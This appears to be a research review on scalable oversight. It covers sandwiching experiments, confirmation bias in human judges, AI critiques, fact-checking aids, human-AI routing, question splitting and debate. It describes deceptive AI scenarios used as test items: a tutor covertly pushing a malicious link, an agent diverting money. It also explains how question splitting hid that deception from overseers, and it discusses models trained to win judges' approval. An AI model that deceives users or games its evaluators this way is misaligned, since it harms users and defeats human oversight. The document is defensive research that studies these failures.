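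The two tasks were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. The AI, a chatbot built by Anthropic, received the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the AI and then a different 100 without it.

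| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with AI, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals working with the AI scored about ten points higher than the AI's best result on its own, so the teams achieved complementarity on both tasks. They still scored well below the experts, although the MMLU figure for experts is only a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

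The averages come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five, but left out one on each task who scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Excluding them is defensible because sandwiching requires people who know less than the AI, but it also removed the participants the AI was least likely to help.

The participants were sometimes wrong even when they were very confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their weighted vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, but was right only 81% of the time. Without an answer key, they would have had no reason to doubt any of those answers.

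### Were the participants really judging the AI?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the conversations from this experiment in *Confirmation bias* and were less hopeful. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed the AI's mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

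The message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole MMLU result. If people guessed among four options whenever they didn't know, a score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they kept those answers and took the AI's on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%.

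The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that task. QuALITY participants could check the AI by asking it for a quotation and then looking for the passage in the story. The QuALITY result is better evidence that people were evaluating the AI's answers, but it depends on their having a trustworthy text.

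The difference matters because the simple strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. It requires no skill at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two studies with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

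In one study, 192 online participants each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The AI had been right about three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's original answers.

On the one question in four that the AI had got wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants (38%) ended up with the right answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in the AI's replies, used the replies to work out the answer, or both.

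Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before their conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 69%. But they did significantly better where the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also made people less ready to move towards the AI's answer, and because that answer was usually right, the probabilities they stated were less accurate overall.

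The other study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked on 48 questions. For each one they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

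Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI output, scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that combining AI answers with human research worked better than either alone. It probably could have, because if people's research mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, choosing the correct answer whenever either was right would have given about 93%.

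After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research taught them something. But even the freelancers who stood to earn $15 for each right answer became more confident in the AI's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They think people became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This could easily have happened in one of their examples, where the question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in a single word, yet two of the six points on GPT-4's list were about phrases that appeared in both. Someone who confirmed those phrases would have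 found GPT-4 reliable without learning anything about which sentence was right.

This could affect any method in which evaluators know, or can guess, what the AI has claimed. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator checking whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, is true. The evaluator may believe the claim before the evaluation begins.

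They recommend testing every new method against the simplest alternative, in which people just read the AI's preferred answer and its argument. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a method had beaten that alternative.

### Longer tasks, missing information and artificial judges

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but few professional tasks look like them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a longer piece of work. A user who can't fully specify or check what they want works with a strong model to write a document describing what a piece of software should do. An expert judges the finished document but doesn't help produce it. The measure of success is how close the user gets to what an expert supervisor would have achieved.

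Researchers can also create the gap between experts and non-experts by withholding information. *automation collapse*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls one version "parameterised sandwiching". People with extra context provide the answer key, and researchers check whether feedback from people without that context leads an AI to the same answers. QuALITY relies on a similar gap, because people with unlimited time can read the whole story. Researchers could make the task gradually harder by varying how much information they withhold, and see when a method starts to fail.

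However, lacking information is different from lacking skill. Someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but someone who has never studied chemistry may not understand the crucial step of a chemistry argument even when the AI points to it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that success on tasks made artificially hard by withholding information may not carry over to more complex real tasks.

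Another version replaces the people with a weaker language model, which judges the work of a stronger one. Researchers can then try a new method in hours instead of spending weeks recruiting and training participants. But if the two models differ only in capability, the weaker one's best strategy is to accept everything the stronger one says, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers can avoid this by telling the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer some of the time, but this scripted conflict may not resemble how a real AI would mislead people.

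Language models also don't judge exactly as people do. Recchia and colleagues compare their study of arguments for both answers with earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who used weak language models as judges. In both studies, seeing arguments for both answers helped the judges when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, seeing both arguments made the model judges less accurate, but the human participants showed no such loss. Experiments with models alone can therefore rule out bad methods cheaply, but a method that passes still has to work with people.

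### Other sources of ground truth

Sandwiching usually relies on an expert's answer key. Researchers can get ground truth in other ways, each of which depends on a different assumption:

| Source | What it measures | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors evaluators catch | Natural errors are about as easy to notice | Evaluators may catch the planted errors and miss the real ones |
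| Later outcomes | Whether a judgement turned out to be right | Someone records the outcome, and it depends mainly on what was judged | Luck can hide a bad judgement, and rejected options may never have an outcome |
| Agreement among experts | How closely evaluators match specialists | Experts don't all make the same mistake | A shared mistake becomes the right answer |
| Computer-checked proof | Whether a formal statement has been proved | The formal statement means what people intended | Skill at judging proofs may not carry over to other work |

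Researchers can plant errors in solutions and test whether an evaluator finds them. The FindTheFlaws collection includes wrong solutions to 191 of the GPQA Diamond science questions. GPT-4 drafted them, and experts, most of whom had PhDs, rewrote most of the drafts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts also marked the first wrong step in each solution, so researchers can check whether an evaluator found the real flaw or rejected the solution for a bad reason.

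Another part of the collection contains medical answers with errors that GPT-4 made on its own. A single clinician's verdict on whether an answer was sound matched the key 58% of the time. When an answer was flawed, the clinician described the same flaw as the key only 34% of the time.

How many errors people catch depends on which ones the researchers plant. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated teaching videos on a five-point scale and then reviewed an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had altered. The reviewers clearly disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the accurate ones. They caught 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones.

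Suppose evaluators catch 44% of planted errors and also report 22 natural ones. If natural errors are just as easy to catch, there were about 50 of them, and evaluators missed about 28. If evaluators catch natural errors only half as often, there were about 100, and they missed about 78. We can't tell from the planted errors which is true.

A planted error must also really be an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise flawed designs for machine-learning experiments. To check the test items, people compared the original and tampered designs of an experiment, learned which was which, and then said whether the item was valid. This check can remove items where the tampering did no harm. But people who know where the change is may find the flaw obvious when an ordinary evaluator would not.

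A way of judging can be tested against later outcomes, such as the cancers diagnosed between screenings in the Swedish mammography trial. These outcomes don't depend on whether experts find an argument convincing, so they are also useful for checking the experts. But they often take years, and the AI may be obsolete by then.

Outcomes can also be missing for important cases. If a company runs trials only of the drugs that its evaluators approve, it will learn which of those drugs don't work, but not which of the rejected drugs would have worked. Testing a random sample of the rejected drugs would help, if the company can afford it. Even when an outcome is known, a single one is weak evidence of whether an uncertain judgement was sound.

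**Agreement among experts.** Two clinicians answered each medical question in FindTheFlaws, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key had been wrong, or whether the two reflected different practice in Britain and the United States. They left those questions out of their main results. Leaving them out makes the remaining answers in the key more trustworthy but probably makes the test easier, because experts are more likely to disagree about hard questions.

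Experts' answers can also depend on what they believe about the AI. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI did badly on these questions. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the AI less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' answers hardly changed.

Agreement can hide a mistake that everyone makes. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 reviewers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. An answer key based on their average rating would have counted the AI's correct objection as an error.

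Letting the AI influence the answer key causes the opposite problem. Against a key that a researcher set after reading the AI's comments, the reviewers' average error fell by 0.14 points once they had seen the AI's ratings. Against keys based only on the reviewers' own first ratings, it fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Those keys may also be biased, in favour of the first ratings, so the true benefit is uncertain. Under any key, some of the improvement could come from the reviewers having a second attempt.

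Replacing the experts with several AI models does not solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that two models may both judge an answer balanced when a specialist would not.

Experts who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that answers wrongly will then pick the ruled-out option one time in three. If the AI picks ruled-out options on 5% of questions, it must be wrong on about 15% of them and right on 85%. In general, with K options,

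accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions where the AI picks the ruled-out option)

The weak point is the assumption that options are ruled out at random. If experts rule out only absurd options that no AI would choose, the AI will seem to be right every time.

**Computer-checked proof.** An expert answer key is limited to what experts know, but a computer can check a proof too long for any person to read, as it did with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers could ask people to judge an AI's argument in ordinary language without showing them the result of the formal check. This would test judges on problems too hard for any human expert to mark.

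It would work only for problems that people can state formally, and the ordinary-language argument would have to match the formal one. Judges who do well might also be relying on the fact that one wrong step can make a whole mathematical proof invalid. A legal or medical argument can hold up despite one weak step, and it can also fail because of something it leaves out.

### Carrying the result over to tasks without a key

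A method can pass all of these tests and still fail on the work people need it for. That work will be harder than the test tasks, the AI will be more capable, and it may have learned in training what its judges approve of.

To learn about harder tasks, researchers need to vary the difficulty. Recchia and colleagues point out that one encouraging study of debate changed the strength of the models but kept the questions equally hard. A better test would use the same judges and method at several levels of difficulty. Researchers could use accuracy on the easier levels to predict accuracy on the hardest, and only then look at the answer key. If the predictions usually held, researchers would have some reason to trust a prediction for slightly harder tasks that have no key. It would also help to check whether judges find the real flaw, because judges who reject wrong answers for bad reasons may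 be relying on clues that harder tasks won't contain.

Much of the MMLU result may be due to participants knowing things that the AI did not, an advantage that will shrink as AI becomes more capable. Researchers can repeat an experiment with each new model, on subjects where the participants have no special knowledge, and compare the result with accepting every AI answer. They should report accuracy separately for the answers that the AI got wrong, which requires more questions as the AI improves. Collecting 100 errors takes about 400 questions if the AI is wrong 25% of the time, but about 5,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

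An AI that has learned to win its judges' approval is a more serious problem. In Recchia and colleagues' study with GPT-3.5, many participants who overcame its mistakes did so by catching contradictions. The researchers warn that this won't work on a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong. Bowman and colleagues' participants also cross-examined their AI, which its developers had trained to be helpful.

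Researchers could test this directly by training an AI to win the approval of judges who use the method, then measuring how often the judges approve its wrong answers to new questions. Wen and colleagues compared approval before and after this kind of training in their study of misleading answers, but flaws in the training set-up limit what the study shows. Judges who resist one such AI might still be fooled by tricks it did not learn, so researchers would have to repeat the test with more training and stronger models to see whether the judges begin to approve more wrong answers.

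## Which forms of AI help make human evaluators more accurate?

An AI can help an evaluator by pointing out flaws, collecting evidence, suggesting answers or breaking a question into smaller ones. Researchers at OpenAI started with AI that points out flaws, because confirming that a program has a particular bug is easier than finding the bug.

### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. They then asked paid labellers to find as many faults as they could in summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

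Labellers who saw AI critiques of summaries listed about 50% more faults and took little longer. Because they might have been accepting bad criticisms of good summaries, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not, so the lists of faults grew longer without becoming noticeably less accurate.

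This is good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but it doesn't show that the labellers became better at approving good work, because they were only asked to find faults. They rated the model's own summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average with the critiques and 5.6 without, and the largest increase in the faults they found was in minor ones. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain what was wrong with it, in which case its critique wouldn't help an evaluator find the flaw.

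McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to find them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the same code for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of cases.

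In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "/safedir2".

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques identified more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Suppose a program has five bugs. A short critique might list two real bugs and no false ones, while a long critique might list four real bugs and three false ones. The long critique is better for an evaluator who can quickly dismiss false reports, but it may lead one who can't to reject or try to fix code that worked.

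Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's unedited critiques and contained fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering the model's output rather than by finding bugs it had missed.

People and AI can also swap these jobs. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts long descriptions of video clips, trained people criticise the drafts, and the model revises them. The people looked for mistakes such as calling the subject's left hand the right hand because it appears on the right of the picture. In a user study, this was faster and more accurate than having people edit the descriptions themselves, presumably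 because they could concentrate on checking instead of writing.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A critique gives the evaluator an opinion as well as something to check. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested whether evaluators do better without the opinion. Their AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. It worked through each sentence in five steps:

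1. Break the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes from the search results, with links. A program rejected the output if a quote was not word for word.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

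Because these parts were separate, the researchers could show some and hide others. They were most interested in the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, since a routing rule would send those to people. They compared ten conditions, with a different group of about 70 online workers in each. One group had no help, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotes. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full analyses that argued for opposite verdicts.

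The results for three of these groups show the main pattern:

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

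Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the two opposing analyses, neither significantly different from accuracy with no help.

The AI's verdict was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences. Adding its reasoning and verdicts would lead a typical worker to judge about 25 more of those sentences correctly, but about 18 more of the other 111 incorrectly. With only the search results and quotes, the worker would judge about 14 more sentences correctly where the AI was right and 3 more where it was wrong.

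An evaluator who sees the AI's verdict can accept it without reading anything else, but one given only quotes has to work out what they imply. The quotes may also be reliable even when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right web page and then misread it.

Whether to show people the AI's verdict depends on how often the AI is right about the sentences they are checking. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, verdicts with reasoning would beat quotes alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, it would be better to accept the AI's verdict without asking a person, so showing people the verdict would be the best choice only in the narrow range between the two. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they later tested three kinds of help on all 1,918 sentences. Where the AI was confident, workers did better with its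 verdicts than with quotes alone, but the AI by itself did better still.

Some workers were offered a bonus that would double their pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Even with this bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong.

### When the evaluators had practised

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings per sentence from workers who saw the search results and quotes, and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using it for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

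The quotes may not account for the whole two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, because the unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the later round was open to workers who had already practised the task. In a final round, the researchers tested workers with and without help at the same time. The average unaided worker now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing gave 90.3% with unaided workers and 90.5% with workers who saw the quotes, so the quotes no longer made a meaningful difference.

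Showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now lowered the average worker's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Experienced workers may have learned to find good evidence for themselves, in which case the quotes would add little. The workers who kept coming back may also have been better from the start, since people were not randomly assigned to practise. The ten-condition comparison is better evidence that quotes help than the 91.3% figure, because it compared groups from the same pool at about the same time. It shows that quotes helped relatively inexperienced evaluators. A company that tested its tools only on new evaluators could keep using them after those evaluators had gained experience and the tools had stopped helping, or had begun to make them less accurate.

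### Nine sources instead of one

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions that require a web search, questions about long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, and records of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and at least three online workers also answered each one.

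The researchers dropped one source from the routing tests because the AI was right on 98% of it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set their routing thresholds and tested the routing rules on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and the workers' majority vote was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, only four more items than the AI alone.

The complementarity region contained 85 items (8.9% of the total), so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. One of the best routing rules sent only nine of them to people.

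Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of help on the items where the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In one, they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, hoping people would weigh one against the other. Individual workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

About two-thirds of the gain came on items the AI got right, where workers' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but the change was not significant. When the AI was wrong, workers still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Suggestions seemed most useful when they directed people to a passage in a long text that people could check. On tedious puzzles, people tended to use the suggestions as a shortcut.

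The other form of help, subtask delegation, splits a question into parts:

1. GPT-5-mini breaks the question into smaller ones, about nine on average. It answers each of them and states its confidence.
2. A worker must answer every part where that confidence is below 80%, and may correct the others.
3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

The table shows how many of the 122 items each method got right, using majority votes. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

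| Task | Items | People alone | People shown two answers | Question split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search questions | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
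| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much, since one or two items can change the order, but the failures on science and deception are large enough to need explaining.

Splitting a question into parts works well when the parts are separate facts. For example, people can identify a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events by looking up each event separately. People probably contributed little to the gain on long stories, because GPT-5-mini answered almost every part itself and the final score matched the model's own score.

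The science questions required people to combine several kinds of evidence, such as a molecule's symmetry and the results of a chemical test. On some questions, GPT-5-mini gave confident but wrong answers to every part, and the final step had no way to catch the mistake. The comparison with unaided people is also somewhat unfair, because the right answer was always listed first and people chose the first option 38% of the time. Their six correct answers therefore probably overstate what they knew.

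Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a question reduces over-reliance because people don't see the AI's answers. But their interface displayed a proposed answer for each part, so the experiment can't establish that explanation.

### How splitting a question hid the deception

In the deception tasks, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Unaided people got nine of the 17 low-confidence items right, but splitting the question reduced this to zero.

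In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten gardening questions, on subjects such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and its confidence was high enough for it to answer all of them without a person.

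None of these questions was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the workers could have answered them all correctly without exposing the deception. GPT-5-mini had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question that people were supposed to answer.

A better prompt might help. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to check, for each stretch of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. Even then, some deception may be visible only across several steps. For example, a request for a researcher's email address can look innocent until the reader notices how the assistant steered the conversation towards it.

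### Why confidence did not show where people were needed

Routing by confidence works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. One way to measure this is to pick one of the AI's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, and see how often the AI was more confident in the right one. If confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, this happens 50% of the time.

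In a sample of 191 items from eight sources, GPT-5-mini's best confidence measure scored 81% on this test. On the deception tasks, the score fell to about 50%, and none of the 39 ways of calculating confidence that Xu and colleagues tried scored above about 52%. Better calibration can't fix this, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

Across the whole test set, the AI's confidence was somewhat informative, but it often picked out the wrong items to give to people. Its average confidence was 77–81% on items it got right, 65% on the 85 items that only people got right, and 52% on items that both got wrong. Giving people the items below a low confidence threshold therefore mostly gives them questions they can't answer either, while a higher threshold also gives them many that the AI would have got right. Even a threshold chosen after seeing the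 answers would have raised accuracy only to 69.5%.

The kind of question might be a better guide. In the conversations with a hidden agenda, people were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats such as disguised links. Among the web search questions, each of the 12 that only people got right could be answered with one simple search. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by looking through the results, so they needed to be tested on new data.

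In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a language model use such patterns to decide which items to send to people. This method corrected more of the AI's errors than a rule based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

### Why the gains differed so much

Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the fact-checking study, because people took 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points across the nine sources. On the 122 low-confidence items from the other study, the majority vote of unaided people was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered accuracy.

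Some of this difference comes from how well people's skills matched the tasks. Both studies recruited online workers, who can often check a simple factual claim by searching the web. They are much less likely to answer a graduate-level chemistry question correctly, even when the AI also does poorly on it. Routing might have helped more if the studies had recruited specialists.

The AI systems also differed. Jain and colleagues trained their checker for one task, on which its confidence was fairly well calibrated. GPT-5-mini is a general-purpose model that answered many kinds of question, and its confidence was informative on some kinds and useless on others. Because each study used only one model, we can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks.

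Neither estimate of the gain is very reliable. The fact-checking result may be slightly too high because of how the researchers chose the threshold. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem, but they planned the size of their study around the larger effect in the fact-checking study, so they had only about a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they observed. Their 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, and it doesn't establish whether routing works across these tasks.

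Shi and colleagues ran a larger test, though it was not fully independent because Rishub Jain led all three projects. In it, 416 people judged 3,957 items related to AI safety, from tasks chosen because the AI made many mistakes on them. People and AI were about equally accurate here, at 62.5% for the people's majority vote and 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. The complementarity region was also larger, at 12.7% of items, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

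Routing still didn't help on average. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. So people being much less accurate than the AI doesn't fully explain the small gain across the nine sources. Even where people and the AI were similarly accurate and made different mistakes, the rules didn't reliably select the correct answer.

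Shi and colleagues also tested revised versions of both forms of help. One showed three candidate answers in random order, with the AI's confidence hidden, to discourage people from simply taking the top answer. The other split questions into parts and explained how each part related to the overall aim. The majority vote's accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the parts. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes:

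| Form of help | AI compared with | People right when AI wrong: no help | People right when AI wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split into parts | Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People with help did better when the AI was right, so the loss did not show in the overall scores. The loss could matter a great deal for safety. One dataset contained detailed plans for robots, some of them dangerous. People judged 89.7% of the dangerous plans correctly without help, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and 84.9% when they worked through parts.

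The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On one dataset, the apparent advantage of splitting came mostly from a software error, which the researchers corrected. The software had discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. The assisted interfaces avoided this problem by limiting what people could type.

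In both the fact-checking study and the nine-source study, seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy where the AI was right but didn't reliably help them notice where it was wrong. In the fact-checking study, showing verdicts with the reasoning made people clearly worse at noticing the AI's errors. In the nine-source study, showing two answers brought no significant improvement. Both studies also found that people and the AI make some different mistakes, and that a majority vote is more accurate than a typical individual. In the nine-source study, a majority vote without AI help raised accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%.

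Only Jain and colleagues tested giving evaluators evidence without a verdict, so it isn't clear whether this would help on other tasks. An evaluator looking for deception can't settle the question with a web search. The closest equivalent may be a display that Xu and colleagues propose but have not tested, which would show the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The highlights would still partly reveal the AI's opinion, and people might not read the unmarked passages carefully.

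## Does hearing two AIs argue help a person judge?

A single AI helper can mislead an evaluator who has no way to check it. Debate adds a second AI, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
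3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The proposal is to use debate to train AI. Once trained, the AI could answer questions directly, with no opponent or judge. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both AIs do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues left the question of where the claim holds to experiments.

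Suppose a judge wants to know what a company's 1,024 invoices add up to, but has time to read only one of them. One AI says $510,000 and the other says $500,000. The judge asks the first AI to split its total between the first 512 invoices and the rest, and it answers $260,000 and $250,000. The second AI replies that the first 512 come to $250,000. The first AI then has to split its $260,000 between two sets of 256, the second AI says which of those figures is wrong, and so on. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which is for $12,000 according to the first AI and $2,000 according to the second. The judge reads it, sees $2,000 and declares the second AI the winner.

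The judge only had to check that each pair of figures added up and then read one invoice. If the first AI had told the truth, its opponent would have had no false figure to point to. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

They also give an example in ordinary language, in which two AIs debate where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge could change their mind after each of these statements, so the debate should end only when neither AI can say anything that would change it again.

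In an idealised version of debate, the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that checks answers without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because they don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

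### Stories the judge could not see

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had people debate mainly physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Later experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about stories from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The human debaters had read a story that the judges had not, but the judges could ask questions and see genuine quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training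 on human feedback. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy).

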